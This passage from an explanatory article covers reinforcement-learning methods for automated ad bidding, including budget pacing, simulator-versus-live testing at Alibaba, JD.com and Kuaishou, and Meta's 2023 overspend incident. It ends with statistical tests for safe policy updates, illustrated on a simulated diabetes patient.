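An impression adds to this total only if *v* is greater than λ*c*. Economists call λ the *shadow price* of the budget, meaning the value one more cent would buy.

Suppose four impressions arrive in the order below and the budget is 10 cents.

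| Impression | Value | Price (cents) | Value per cent | Bid if λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Fourth | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

If λ is 1.25, the software loses the first impression and wins the other three, which cost exactly 10 cents and have a total value of 20. If λ is 0.8, every bid is high enough to win, but the software spends 7 cents on the first two impressions and can't afford either of the others, so the total value is 11. If λ is 2.5, it wins only the second impression, for a value of 6, and leaves 8 cents unspent.

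The rule depends on the type of auction. Google's ad exchange switched in 2019 to *first-price auctions*, in which winners pay their own bids, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace* (2022) shows that software in these auctions has to bid somewhat less than *v*/λ. Advertisers may not know which type of auction they are in. The US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon in August 2026 over an undisclosed minimum price. They allege that this minimum made advertisers pay their full bid 79% of the time, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says*. If that is true, software that relied on second-price rules would have bid too much.

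### Why λ has to change during the day

The right λ depends on future impressions and on rivals' bids, which may change. Zhang and colleagues set λ so that the day's expected cost equals the budget. They warn that the money will then run out early about half the time, because the actual cost is as likely to be above the expected cost as below it.

The previous day's best λ is a poor guide too. When Wu and colleagues tested their bidding software on 500 campaigns, they started each day with the λ that would have been best the day before. Only 80 of the campaigns started within 20% of the best λ for the new day.

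A simple remedy is to adjust λ according to spending. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a method that lowers bids slightly after any auction that costs more than the budget's average per auction, and raises them slightly after any that costs less. If values and prices always come from the same distribution, the method's shortfall from the best possible result is guaranteed to grow only with the square root of the number of auctions, so 100 times as many auctions bring only 10 times the shortfall. But the guarantee does not apply if the market changes during the day. Steady spending is then a mistake, because the advertiser should save money for the hours when the same amount buys more.

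### Planning from a model of the market

Cai, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, had software plan ahead using a model of the market. They estimated from past auctions how often each price occurs and how likely an average impression is to lead to a click. They then calculated *V*(*t*, *b*), the expected number of clicks with *t* auctions and a budget of *b* remaining. This number is zero when no auctions are left. They used that to calculate the values for one auction left, then used those to calculate the values for two, and so on, a procedure called *dynamic programming*.

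The software bids the highest price δ for which

θ + *V*(*t* − 1, *b* − δ) ≥ *V*(*t* − 1, *b*)

where θ is the chance that this impression leads to a click. In other words, the click has to be worth at least as much as the later clicks that the money could have bought. Suppose θ is 0.003. If spending 4 cents would reduce the expected number of later clicks by 0.0028 and spending 5 cents would reduce it by 0.0035, the software bids 4.

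Cai and colleagues tested this on a public set of auctions from the Chinese advertising company iPinYou, covering nine campaigns and 19.5 million impressions. They compared it with *linear bidding*, which multiplies the predicted chance of a click by a fixed number and so amounts to using a fixed λ. On one of the tightest budgets, their method won 1,536 clicks in total and linear bidding won 1,415, a gain of 8.6%. Their average of the nine campaigns' percentage gains was higher, at 16%, because it gives small campaigns as much weight as large ones.

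Cai and colleagues also ran a live test on Vlion, a commercial ad platform. For four days in July 2016, the platform randomly split visitors' bid requests between the two methods, which had equal budgets on five campaigns. The planning method got 44.7% more clicks. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than replaying old auctions, but they give no margin of error, and the gain is much larger than their offline results suggest.

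The method has two weaknesses. Its table needs an entry for every combination of auctions remaining and money remaining, so Cai and colleagues had to use a neural network to extend the method to larger campaigns. The method also assumes that prices will follow past patterns.

### Alibaba's software for adjusting λ

Cai and colleagues had considered learning directly from experience, without a model of the market, but expected it to work poorly with so many situations and so few clicks. In 2018, Wu and colleagues made the problem much smaller. An advertiser may face billions of impressions a day, but Wu's software makes only 96 decisions, one every 15 minutes. Each decision sets λ, and the formula *v*/λ then determines every bid until the next decision.

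The state consists of seven numbers:

- the time step
- the budget remaining
- the number of adjustments left in the day
- the rate at which the budget is being used up
- the average cost of a thousand impressions won
- the share of auctions won
- the value won in the previous step

The software can leave λ unchanged, or raise or lower it by 1%, 3% or 8%. These small steps compound, so nine consecutive cuts of 8% over two and a quarter hours more than halve λ, which more than doubles every bid.

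Wu and colleagues used a *deep Q-network*, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the return from each of the seven possible adjustments. In theory, one adjustment should be best, and the estimates should decrease steadily on either side of it. If the estimates had more than one peak, the researchers treated them as unreliable and made the software choose at random at least half the time. In live auctions, that much random choice would require some way of limiting losses.

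Their main data came from a large Chinese e-commerce platform and covered 2 billion impressions over ten days in January 2018. The researchers trained the software on the first seven days and tested it on the last three. They scored each method by dividing the value it won by the most it could have won with the best λ, which they calculated afterwards.

The comparison included a fixed λ, Cai and colleagues' planning method, and a rule that adjusts bids to the pace of spending. The rule multiplies each bid by the share of the budget remaining divided by the share of the day remaining. With 40% of the budget and 50% of the day left, it cuts every bid by a fifth.

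| Starting λ compared with the day's best | Fixed λ | Spending rule | Cai and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 100% too low | 44% | 53% | 43% | 88% |
| Up to 20% too low | 86% | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| At least 160% too high | 29% | 67% | 62% | 90% |
| Average of all nine groups | 53% | 81% | 79% | 92% |

The learned policy's advantage came mainly from days when the starting λ was badly wrong. When λ started slightly too low, the planning method did a little better. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 101% over a fixed λ, but that figure averages nine percentage gains. Going from 53% to 92% of the best possible value is an improvement of about 76%.

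The results were less impressive on the iPinYou auctions. The new software won 1,602 clicks, 4.3% more than the planning method's 1,536. It did better on five campaigns, worse on three and the same on one, and two campaigns accounted for nearly all of the gain. The three on which it did worse were among the four with the least accurate click predictions. It lost by only one or two clicks on each, but Wu and colleagues think the pattern makes sense, because errors in the estimate of *v* carry over into *v*/λ.

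The main experiment also scores every method on predicted clicks, because nobody knows whether people would have clicked on advertisements they never saw. A replay also assumes that rivals would have made the same bids whatever the new software did. This is reasonable for one small advertiser, but not if a platform gives the software to thousands at once. Unlike Cai and colleagues, Wu and colleagues publish no results from live use.

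### Why the immediate reward misled the software

With the obvious reward, the value of the impressions won in each 15-minute period, the software achieved only 41.8% of the best possible value. It bid high early in the day, used up the budget and missed better impressions later.

The reward itself was sound, because the rewards for a day add up to exactly what the advertiser wants and Q-learning is supposed to take later rewards into account. The problem was how the software learned. Early in training, its estimates of future value were poor, so the immediate reward dominated and lowering λ always looked good. Once the software had learned to spend early, it rarely had money left in the afternoon, so it had little chance to discover what rewards were available then.

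Wu and colleagues replaced this reward with the highest total value from any day so far on which the software had taken the same action in the same state. If it had lowered λ by 3% in some state on three training days, and those days ended with totals of 67, 95 and 120, the reward would be 120. There were too many pairs of state and action to store, so they trained a second neural network, RewardNet, to predict these rewards. With the new reward, the software achieved 89.3% of the best possible value.

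The new reward provably leads to the same best policy as the original one if every day starts in the same state and an action in a given state always has the same result. Real auctions meet neither condition. When results depend on luck, a reward based on the best day favours gambles. Suppose one action always leads to a total of 120, while another leads to 130 one day in ten and 60 on the rest, an average of 67. Once a lucky day has occurred, the second action gets the higher new reward. The reward worked well in experiments on three days of test data, but the proof does not guarantee that it will do so elsewhere.

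### An update that runs out of money at noon

A bad update can improve every result the advertiser sees in the morning. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of 960 for a day of 96 quarter-hours and spends 10 in each. The advertiser wins a value of 1 in each quarter-hour before noon and 1.5 in each one afterwards, because buyers are more active later. The day's total value is 48 × 1 + 48 × 1.5 = 120.

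An update then lowers λ so that the software spends 20 in each quarter-hour, and the budget runs out at noon. The extra impressions cost more relative to their value, so doubling the spending raises the value only from 1 to 1.4.

| | Existing policy | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Value per quarter-hour, morning | 1 | 1.4 |
| Total at noon | 48 | 67.2 |
| Value per quarter-hour, afternoon | 1.5 | 0 |
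| Total for the day | 120 | 67.2 |
| Money spent | 960 | 960 |

The advertiser loses 44% of the day's value, although the software never exceeds the budget and does better than before in every quarter-hour of the morning. At 3 p.m., three hours after the money ran out, the update would still be slightly ahead on total value, by 67.2 to 66, but the existing policy would overtake it in the next quarter-hour. Anyone who tested the update only in the mornings would therefore approve it.

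After the update, the morning cost of each unit of value rose from 10 to about 14.3, a warning sign that would have been visible from the start. The additional spending bought only 0.04 of value per unit of money, while the same money would have bought 0.15 per unit in the afternoon.

The reward could include a penalty for spending, but the ranking of the two policies would depend on its size. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of money, the existing policy correctly scores higher in each morning quarter-hour, at 0.5 against 0.4 for the updated one. With a penalty of 0.03, the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, and the bad update looks better again. Wu and colleagues decided against such a penalty because finding the right level takes a lot of trial and error. Their whole-day reward would rank the policies correctly, giving the existing one 120 and the updated one 67.2.

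### Who bears the loss

Something very similar happened to Meta's advertisers in late 2025. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025) reports that the platform spent some advertisers' entire daily budgets in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m., leaving no money for when their customers began shopping. Advertisers found it almost impossible to get refunds because Meta had shown their advertisements to real people.

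An earlier failure, on 23 April 2023, shows how large the losses can be. Many advertisers set a high daily budget as a precaution and control their spending with a *cost cap*, a limit on what they will pay for each sale or other result. The caps stopped working that morning, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, although MediaPost reports that companies with cost caps were unaffected. One advertiser, who normally spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday, had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m. without making any sales from it.

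AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a woman who sells homemade clothes and lost $12,500. She usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday, and had to borrow to cover the shortfall. Meta said that accounts had spent no more than 125% of their daily budgets, which its rules allowed. As in the worked example, a limit on total spending did not prevent waste.

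AdExchanger attributes the 2023 failure to technical faults and does not link either failure to reinforcement learning. The two failures show what happens when automated bidding goes wrong, but not how often a learned policy is the cause.

The platform can also lose money and customers. In 2023, agency executives expected Meta to refund half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as advertising credit, and AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* estimated that the total could reach nine digits. A report by The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes small businesses abandoning Meta's platforms after its automated tool repeatedly used up their budgets without producing sales.

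In the short term, however, a platform may not notice a bad update or have much reason to reverse it. The advertiser in the example spends 960 either way, so a platform that monitored only its revenue would see no change. Sometimes the platform's interests conflict directly with the advertiser's. Rijo (2026) argues in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* that they did when Google changed its bidding on 17 August 2026. Before the change, an advertiser might have set a target of $2 in sales for each dollar of advertising and got $4. The change pulled such returns back down towards the target.

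An advertiser's bid can set the price a rival pays. Suppose three advertisers bid 5, 3 and 2 cents for an impression. The first wins and pays the second-highest bid, 3 cents. If an update raises the third advertiser's bid to 4 cents, the first still wins but pays 4. Once the updated software has run out of money, the price falls back to 3. Rivals therefore pay more in the morning and may find bargains in the afternoon. According to MediaPost, the price of a thousand impressions at least doubled for about 36% of some 3,000 advertisers in April 2023. When many of them stopped their campaigns, some larger brands took advantage of the reduced competition.

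Higher prices do the most harm when the budget is fixed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* that the price of a click for one British homeware retailer rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. At those prices, £100 buys about 370 clicks instead of 588, or 37% fewer, even if the retailer's bidding policy has not changed.

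## Learning to bid in live auctions

Chen, Xu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, warn in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding in Display Advertising* that letting bidding software learn by trial and error in live auctions would probably lose money and drive customers away. Companies therefore train the software on logs of past bids or in a simulator, which usually replays old auctions with some random variation.

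### How the simulator misleads

Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, describe two main differences between Alibaba's simulator and its live auctions. One is that the simulator leaves out the first of the live system's two stages. In that stage, about a million advertisers may compete for an impression. The platform roughly estimates the impression's value to each advertiser and passes about a hundred on to the second stage, where it estimates the values accurately and picks a winner. The first stage produces too much data to simulate, so the simulator contains only auctions in which the advertiser reached the second stage. A new policy that bids higher would reach that stage in other auctions too, and the simulator can't show what would happen in them.

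The simulator also keeps prices fixed, like any replay of old auctions. Chen, Xu and colleagues add that in live auctions, many advertisers' software may be learning at once, so each policy enters a market that the others have already changed.

Mou and colleagues scored ten policies in the simulator by how much of the best possible value each one won, then ran each in a live *A/B test*, which compares advertisers using a new policy with others using an existing one. The policy with the best simulator score, 91%, came ninth in the live tests and did 2.5% worse than the existing policy. The lowest-scoring policy, at 81%, came fourth and did 3.8% better. Across all ten, policies with higher simulator scores tended to do worse in the live tests (a rank correlation of about −0.5), although with so few policies that could be chance.

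The simulator still has some use. According to Mou and colleagues, a score below 70% can indicate a poor policy, but a score above 80%, which all ten policies achieved, does not mean a policy will do well live.

### Exploring close to a trusted policy

Mou and colleagues collected data in live auctions while staying close to a policy that already worked. This trusted policy was trained in the simulator and was in use on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. At each time step, it sets a multiplier that turns an impression's estimated value into a bid (1/λ in the earlier bidding rule). For part of the day, the exploring software may use any multiplier within a distance ξ of the trusted policy's, and for the rest of the day it follows the trusted policy exactly.

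Within that range, the chance of trying a multiplier *a* is proportional to

exp(−(*a* − trusted multiplier)² / 2σ² + *Q*(*a*) / κ)

where *Q*(*a*) is the return that the policy in training expects from *a*. The first term favours multipliers close to the trusted one, and the second favours those that look promising. In the live tests κ was 0.3. If two multipliers are equally far from the trusted one but the expected return of one is higher by 0.3, the software tries that one about 2.7 times as often.

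Mou and colleagues then limit how much value a day of exploration can lose. Leaving out a small discount for later rewards, the limit is

|value while exploring − value under the trusted policy| ≤ ξ × *L* × Δ*T*

where Δ*T* is the number of time steps spent exploring. *L* is the most that the day's expected value can change if the multiplier changes by 1 in a single step:

*L* = (*k*₁ + *k*₂) × (*v* + (*k*₃ + *k*₄) × *p*)

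A higher multiplier wins more impressions, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ limit the increase in the two stages of the auction. Each extra impression adds at most the maximum value *v* and costs at most the maximum price *p*, and *k*₃ and *k*₄ limit how much value that money could have bought later.

Suppose the trusted policy wins a value of 1,000 a day and *L* is 5. If the platform will accept a 5% loss, it can lose 50 a day. If the software explores in all 96 quarter-hours, ξ can be at most 50 / (5 × 96), or about 0.10. If it explores for only three hours, or 12 quarter-hours, ξ can be as high as about 0.83. The platform can therefore try small changes all day or larger ones for a short time.

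The limit depends on two assumptions, that a slightly higher multiplier never wins a very large number of extra impressions and that a slightly smaller budget never sharply reduces later value. The first can fail if, for example, a seller sets a minimum price of 5 cents for a thousand similar impressions, because raising a bid from 4.9 to 5.1 cents could then win all of them at once. The formal version of this assumption is also too weak for the proof, because it limits the total number of impressions won rather than the increase. Mou and colleagues' explanation makes clear that they meant the increase. The proof also relies on a linear approximation, so the limit is approximate.

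The limit applies only to exploration. The trained policy can choose multipliers outside the range, so it needs its own live test.

### What the live exploration gained

After each round of exploration, the software trains on the collected data with a cautious form of Q-learning. This method lowers the estimates for bids missing from the data, so that they don't look good merely because they are untried. An extra term keeps the new estimates similar in shape to those from the previous round, which makes the result depend less on the random starting point. The next round of exploration uses the new estimates but stays within the same distance of the original trusted policy.

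Mou and colleagues ran their live tests on Taobao in April and May 2022. In a test with 1,300 advertisers, exploration reduced the value won by 1.83% and raised spending by 0.67%, so each unit of value cost about 2.5% more. Exploring multipliers near the trusted one without favouring the promising ones reduced value by 3.32%. Both losses were within the researchers' 5% limit. The researchers do not say what share of Taobao's traffic the tests involved.

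The researchers then used data from 10,000 advertisers to train four successive policies, which they tested on 1,500 advertisers. The first policy was trained only on records from the trusted policy, without any exploration, and won 3.20% more value than the standard simulator-trained method. After three rounds of exploration the advantage was 3.75%, so most of the improvement came from replacing the simulator with real records.

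The exploration may have added nothing, because the 0.55 points gained during it are much smaller than the spread between training runs. When Mou and colleagues trained their method from ten random starting points, the live results ranged from 0.5% worse than the standard method to 3.0% better, with an average gain of 1.3%.

Bidding logs, like hospital records, are most reliable for refining existing practice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023) reaches this conclusion about a method that uses these logs to adjust the settings of a bidding policy already in use.

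### Generating a plan for the day

Alibaba's researchers later tried a method closer to the one behind image generators. In *AIGB*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a *diffusion model*, which learns to restore examples after random noise has corrupted them. Each example was a day of bidding, recorded as a series of states such as the remaining budget, and labelled with the total value won.

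To bid, the software generates a plan for a day that would yield the highest possible value. A second model works out which multiplier would lead from the current state to the next one in the plan. The software then repeats both steps, taking into account what has actually happened so far. This method avoids a weakness of Q-learning, in which an error in one estimate spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. But, like the best-day reward in Alibaba's 2018 software, it can credit good bidding for results that were due to luck.

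Guo and colleagues first tested their software in a simulated auction. They then ran it on Alibaba's platform from 1 to 8 February 2024 and compared it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that learns from records without estimating the value of untried actions. Each method ran 2,068 advertising plans with the same total budget. The new software produced 2.81% more in sales while spending 0.53% less. They do not report a margin of error or the share of traffic involved.

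### A public test for bidding software

Most researchers have no access to a large advertising platform. *AuctionNet* (2024) offers them a simulated auction based on a real one, a ready-made dataset and results for several standard methods. The dataset has 500,000 bidding histories of 48 steps each, according to Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SEGB*. The tested software takes the place of each of 48 bidders in turn, and its score is

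value won × min((target cost / actual cost)², 1)

where both costs are per sale or other result. Software that pays 20% more than the target keeps only 69% of its score.

AuctionNet and live tests can rank methods very differently. Gao and colleagues found that AIGB scored 70 on AuctionNet with a full budget, while IQL, which AIGB had outperformed in live tests, scored 326. They suspect that AIGB produces impossible plans, such as ones in which the remaining budget rises, because it generates a whole day at once. Their copy of AIGB may also differ from the version Alibaba used.

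Scores from different papers are hard to compare too. In Gao and colleagues' tests, IQL did worse than a method called Decision Transformer (326 to 335), but in another group's tests on the same benchmark, it did better (306 to 300).

The usual scoring procedure also hides poor results. Gao and colleagues ran 30 trials for each position and averaged only the best five. Suppose one policy always scores 100, while another averages 95 with a standard deviation of 10. The second would typically score about 109 by this method and rank higher, although it does worse on average and sometimes does very badly. Guo and colleagues averaged the best five of 50 trials in their own simulator. An advertiser worried about a bad update would learn more from the worst five.

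Newer methods may need that kind of test more. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with the records of cautious bidders and repeatedly trained software like AIGB on its own plans. It soon stopped improving, so they made it favour plans unlike those it had already seen. Within three rounds, it did better on AuctionNet than software trained on the full dataset. Favouring unfamiliar plans is the opposite of staying close to a trusted policy, so success in a simulator is weaker evidence of what the software would do with real budgets.

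### From the benchmark to real budgets

SEGB, developed by Gao and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com, also plans ahead, but only one step at a time, and it learns entirely from records. After testing it on AuctionNet, they gave it 20% of budget and traffic for 23 days from 28 May 2025, then 50% for 11 days. Compared with JD.com's existing system, which imitates past bidding, SEGB raised spending by 15.32% and conversions, such as purchases, by 8.13%, so each conversion cost about 7% more. Return on investment still rose by 3.26%, which would make sense if the extra purchases were larger.

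*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more restricted system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Every two minutes, the part that learns during live use chooses one of five to ten ready-made bidding policies rather than setting bids itself. Once an hour, a large language model adjusts the limits on bids. The system forces each bid to stay within those limits and usually within 20% of the previous bid.

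These limits apply to single bids, but the advertiser's budget and target cost apply to totals, so the limits can't guarantee that every bid respects both, contrary to what Wu, Bai and colleagues say. The system's rules allow limits as high as three times the target cost, and four successive rises of 20% double a bid. Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026), in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, deal with totals more directly. Their model predicts how much a given multiplier would spend and win over the rest of the period. A simple calculation then finds a multiplier that meets the budget and the target, to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

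Kuaishou also tested its system on AuctionNet first. In December 2025 it ran the system for a week on 5% of advertisements, with a total budget of $2.1 million, then for a week on 20%, and then on all of them. During the second week, the value of conversions was 8.1% higher than under the old system. However, the published figures are slightly inconsistent, because they imply that the new system spent about $9.0 million that week, when its campaigns had a total budget of $8.7 million. Wu, Bai and colleagues also report a 3.5% gain in return on investment after the system took over all advertisements. By then no advertisements remained on the old system for comparison, so changes in the market could explain that gain.

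*HMAF* (2026) describes a system that the food delivery company Meituan uses to decide which advertisements to show. The system does not set bids. Meituan retrains one of its models daily and uses the new version only if its accuracy on past data is within 5% of the current version's. This check would catch a badly broken model, but each approved version becomes the next day's standard, so small declines could add up.

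| System | Check before the live test | Share in the first live test reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, exploration (Alibaba) | Mathematical limit and simulated auctions | 1,300 advertisers, share not given |
| AIGB (Alibaba) | Simulated auctions | 2,068 advertising plans, share not given |
| SEGB (JD.com) | AuctionNet | 20% of budget and traffic |
| HOBA (Kuaishou) | AuctionNet | 5% of advertisements |
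| HMAF (Meituan) | Accuracy check for each retrained model | 50% of users |

Testing a new policy on a small share of advertisers first limits the damage, but the result may not hold when everyone gets the policy. Suppose two equal groups of advertisers compete for the same 100 customers and each wins 50. One group gets the new policy and wins 54, leaving 46 for the other. The test shows a 17% advantage, although the total hasn't changed. Once both groups have the new policy, each may win 50 again, possibly at higher prices. This problem affects any test in which the two groups bid against each other.

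### How Meta handled the overspending of April 2023

No published live test reports a disaster, but companies have little reason to publish one. The best-documented case of overspending is Meta's failure of 23 April 2023, which the coverage does not trace to a learned policy. Meta called it a "technical issue". MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* describes a bug that showed advertisements mostly in the morning instead of spreading them over the day.

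The Facebook ads glitch began at 1 a.m. Pacific time, according to a Meta notice quoted in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). Many advertisers found out when they woke up that Sunday. Meta acknowledged the problem within hours of the first reports, according to Social Media Today (2023). MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend* reports that Meta marked it as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern time. That was more than 15 hours after it began, long enough for a system like Kuaishou's to choose a bidding policy about 470 times.

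Refunds took much longer. On 2 May, Meta said "some ad accounts" would receive compensation, and the first refunds arrived on 12 May, almost three weeks after the failure. Bloomberg, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads*, reported that the amounts were inconsistent and that nobody could tell why some businesses got more than others. Many smaller advertisers complained they had to wait longer, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*.

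Meta did not alert every affected advertiser or set up a special refund process, AdExchanger reported two weeks after the failure. Advertisers had to discover the problem themselves and submit weeks of records to show that the day's spending had brought unusually poor results. Those with a personal contact at Meta had a clear advantage. The clothes seller who lost $12,500 sent only a short request stating the amount, and Meta rejected it within days.

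## Testing a new policy statistically before it is used

Requiring every new policy to pass a statistical test before use would reduce the risk to patients and the number of refunds advertisers need. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built such a test into a learning algorithm. The user sets the lowest acceptable performance and δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return a policy that performs worse than that. The algorithm then returns either a new policy or "no solution found", in which case the existing policy stays in use.

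Setting the floor at the existing policy's performance limits the chance of replacing it with a worse one. Suppose the existing policy has an average return of 0.30, and a candidate's average return is estimated from the records at 0.40. The candidate passes only if its lower confidence bound is at least 0.30, so the margin of error can be at most 0.10.

### Separate data for choosing and testing

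A computer may search through thousands of policies, and some will look good by luck. If δ is 5%, a single bad policy has up to a 5% chance of passing the test. With two bad policies, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and with twenty independent ones it can reach 64%.

Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and use it to choose a single candidate policy. They then test that candidate once on the other four-fifths. If a policy looked good only because of chance events in the training set, those events don't improve its test result.

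The search also predicts the lower bound each policy would get in the coming test, and chooses the policy with the best estimated performance among those likely to pass. With few episodes, it still tends to pick a policy that looks excellent in training and then fails the test.

One remedy is to mix the candidate with the existing policy. If the existing policy takes an action 40% of the time and the mix is half and half, the mixed policy must take that action between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by repeatedly holding back part of the training set and checking which mix does best on it. Thomas and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to get up a hill. With mixing, the strictest version of the test needed 400 episodes to approve an improvement, down from 900.

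### How wide the margin has to be

A standard result called *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a margin that is valid for any set of independent values between 0 and *b*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is no lower than the average of *n* values minus

*b* √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 1,000 episodes, a δ of 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.039. The candidate with an estimate of 0.40 would have a lower bound of 0.361 and pass easily.

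That calculation assumes the candidate itself produced the episodes. If they came from another policy, importance sampling multiplies each return by a weight, and *b* becomes the largest possible weighted return. If weights can reach 100, the margin is 3.9. The lower bound is then about −3.5, which is useless because the true value can't be below zero. Reducing the margin to 0.039 again would take ten million episodes. Weights that large are common in sequential decisions, where they multiply at every step.

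Thomas and colleagues get a tighter bound by capping the weighted returns, so that any value above *c* counts as *c*. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. Their margin also depends on how much the capped values vary:

7*c* ln(2/δ) / 3(*n* − 1) + *s* √(2 ln(2/δ) / *n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the capped values. With 1,000 episodes, a δ of 0.05, a cap of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 0.17. That is much better than 3.9, but still too wide for the candidate with an estimate of 0.40. A lower cap narrows the margin but also lowers the average, so the algorithm uses a twentieth of the test data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

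Approximate methods give even smaller margins. Student's *t*-test assumes that averages of many episodes follow a normal distribution, and with a standard deviation of 1 it gives a margin of 0.052. The *bootstrap* draws 2,000 new samples from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the margin. Neither method guarantees that the error rate will stay below δ.

Thomas and colleagues checked all three methods on random numbers with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. They calculated lower bounds that should have been too high no more than 5% of the time. The capped bound was never too high in 100,000 trials. The *t*-test's error rate started below 5% and rose toward it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), reports a longer version of this check, in which the bootstrap's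 error rate was slightly above 5%.

Even the capped bound is valid only if future patients or customers respond as those in the records did, and they may not if conditions change.

### The advertising experiment

Thomas and colleagues tried their algorithm on data from a "Fortune 20 company", one of the twenty largest in the United States. The policy decided which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page. They set the floor at the estimated performance of the existing policy and δ at 5%. The algorithm collected between 50 and 500 episodes at a time, looked for a better policy, and switched if the new policy passed the test.

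Improvements passed the test with the least data when it used the bootstrap and needed the most data with the capped bound. Across the advertising problem and two simpler ones, a change could pass with the bootstrap after as few as 50 episodes. No policy that passed in the advertising experiment performed below the floor. But the researchers ran each version only ten times, and a method that failed in a quarter of runs would still have about a 6% chance of no failures in ten. They also scored the policies on simulated episodes, so the experiment does not show how the policies would have performed with live visitors.

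The version used in the experiments kept old test data for later tests. This gives each test more data, but it weakens the guarantee after the first policy change, because earlier test results have influenced which policies are tested later. A stricter version discards the test data each time it accepts a policy.

The 5% limit also applies to each test separately. If ten updates each had an independent 5% chance of being bad, there would be a 40% chance of at least one bad update. A company that retrains its software every day would need a much smaller δ, and therefore more data for each test.

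An example in Thomas's thesis shows how cautious the capped bound is. With 100,000 episodes of advertising data, the lower bound on a new policy's click rate was 0.447%, compared with the existing policy's rate of 0.432%. The new policy's "true" rate, as the thesis calls it, was 0.496%. The company could be confident of only 3.5% more clicks, although the real gain was about 15%. If the bound had fallen equally far short for a policy with a real gain of 10%, that policy would have failed the test.

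### Setting a limit on a particular harm

A floor on the return does not prevent an update from causing more of one harm while improving something else. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed letting the user limit the harm separately. They call algorithms that do this *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. Such an algorithm must satisfy

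Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *D* is the data, *a* is the algorithm, and *a*(*D*) is the policy the algorithm returns. The function *g* measures harm and is above zero when the harm is unacceptable. The probability is over the data, as in the earlier definition of a bad update.

For reinforcement learning, *g* can be the average harm under the new policy minus the average harm under the existing one. If hypoglycaemia occurs on 10% of days now and would occur on 8% under the new policy, *g* is −0.02 and the policy is acceptable, but a rate of 13% would make *g* 0.03 and the policy unacceptable. The algorithm has only estimates of these rates, so it must return "no solution found" unless they establish with enough confidence that *g* is zero or less.

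The user needs to recognise the harm in a record but doesn't need to know which policies cause it. That is easier than choosing a penalty, which has to be large enough to prevent the harm without outweighing the rest of the reward. The user can also limit several harms, each with its own δ. The 2015 method is the special case of this framework in which the only harm is a lower return.

### Two hundred trials on a simulated patient

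Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on one adult in a newer version of the simulator Bastani used. An imagined doctor proposed ranges for the two numbers in the bolus formula, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day, the patient used a pair of values drawn at random from these ranges. The algorithm then had to choose one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of the original size, that the researchers had defined in advance.

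The doctor's range included the CR that worked best for this patient, about 10, and dangerous settings near 8.5, which caused frequent hypoglycaemia. The reward penalised a reading below 108 mg/dL twice as heavily as one equally far above it. The separate measure of harm used the same penalty for low readings and ignored high ones. The researchers set δ at 5%.

With only 27 candidates, the researchers did not need to split the data. They tested every candidate on all of it but made each test stricter by dividing the 5% chance of error among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's range. Each bound could therefore be wrong only 0.18% of the time, which made its margin about 1.8 times as wide. This would not work for a search through thousands of policies, because the margins grow with the number of policies tested.

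The problem was also much easier than sepsis treatment because each day involved only one choice of settings, so there was no need to multiply weights across a series of decisions. The algorithm could evaluate a candidate region using the days when the random settings fell inside it, about a quarter of the total.

For comparison, the researchers ran a standard method that chose the region with the best estimated return without testing it for harm. With little data, this method often increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. After 30 days, each region would contain only seven or eight days of data, so a dangerous region could look best because few lows had occurred on those days. A heavier penalty would not have solved this, because the method sometimes chose regions that lowered even the return it was meant to raise.

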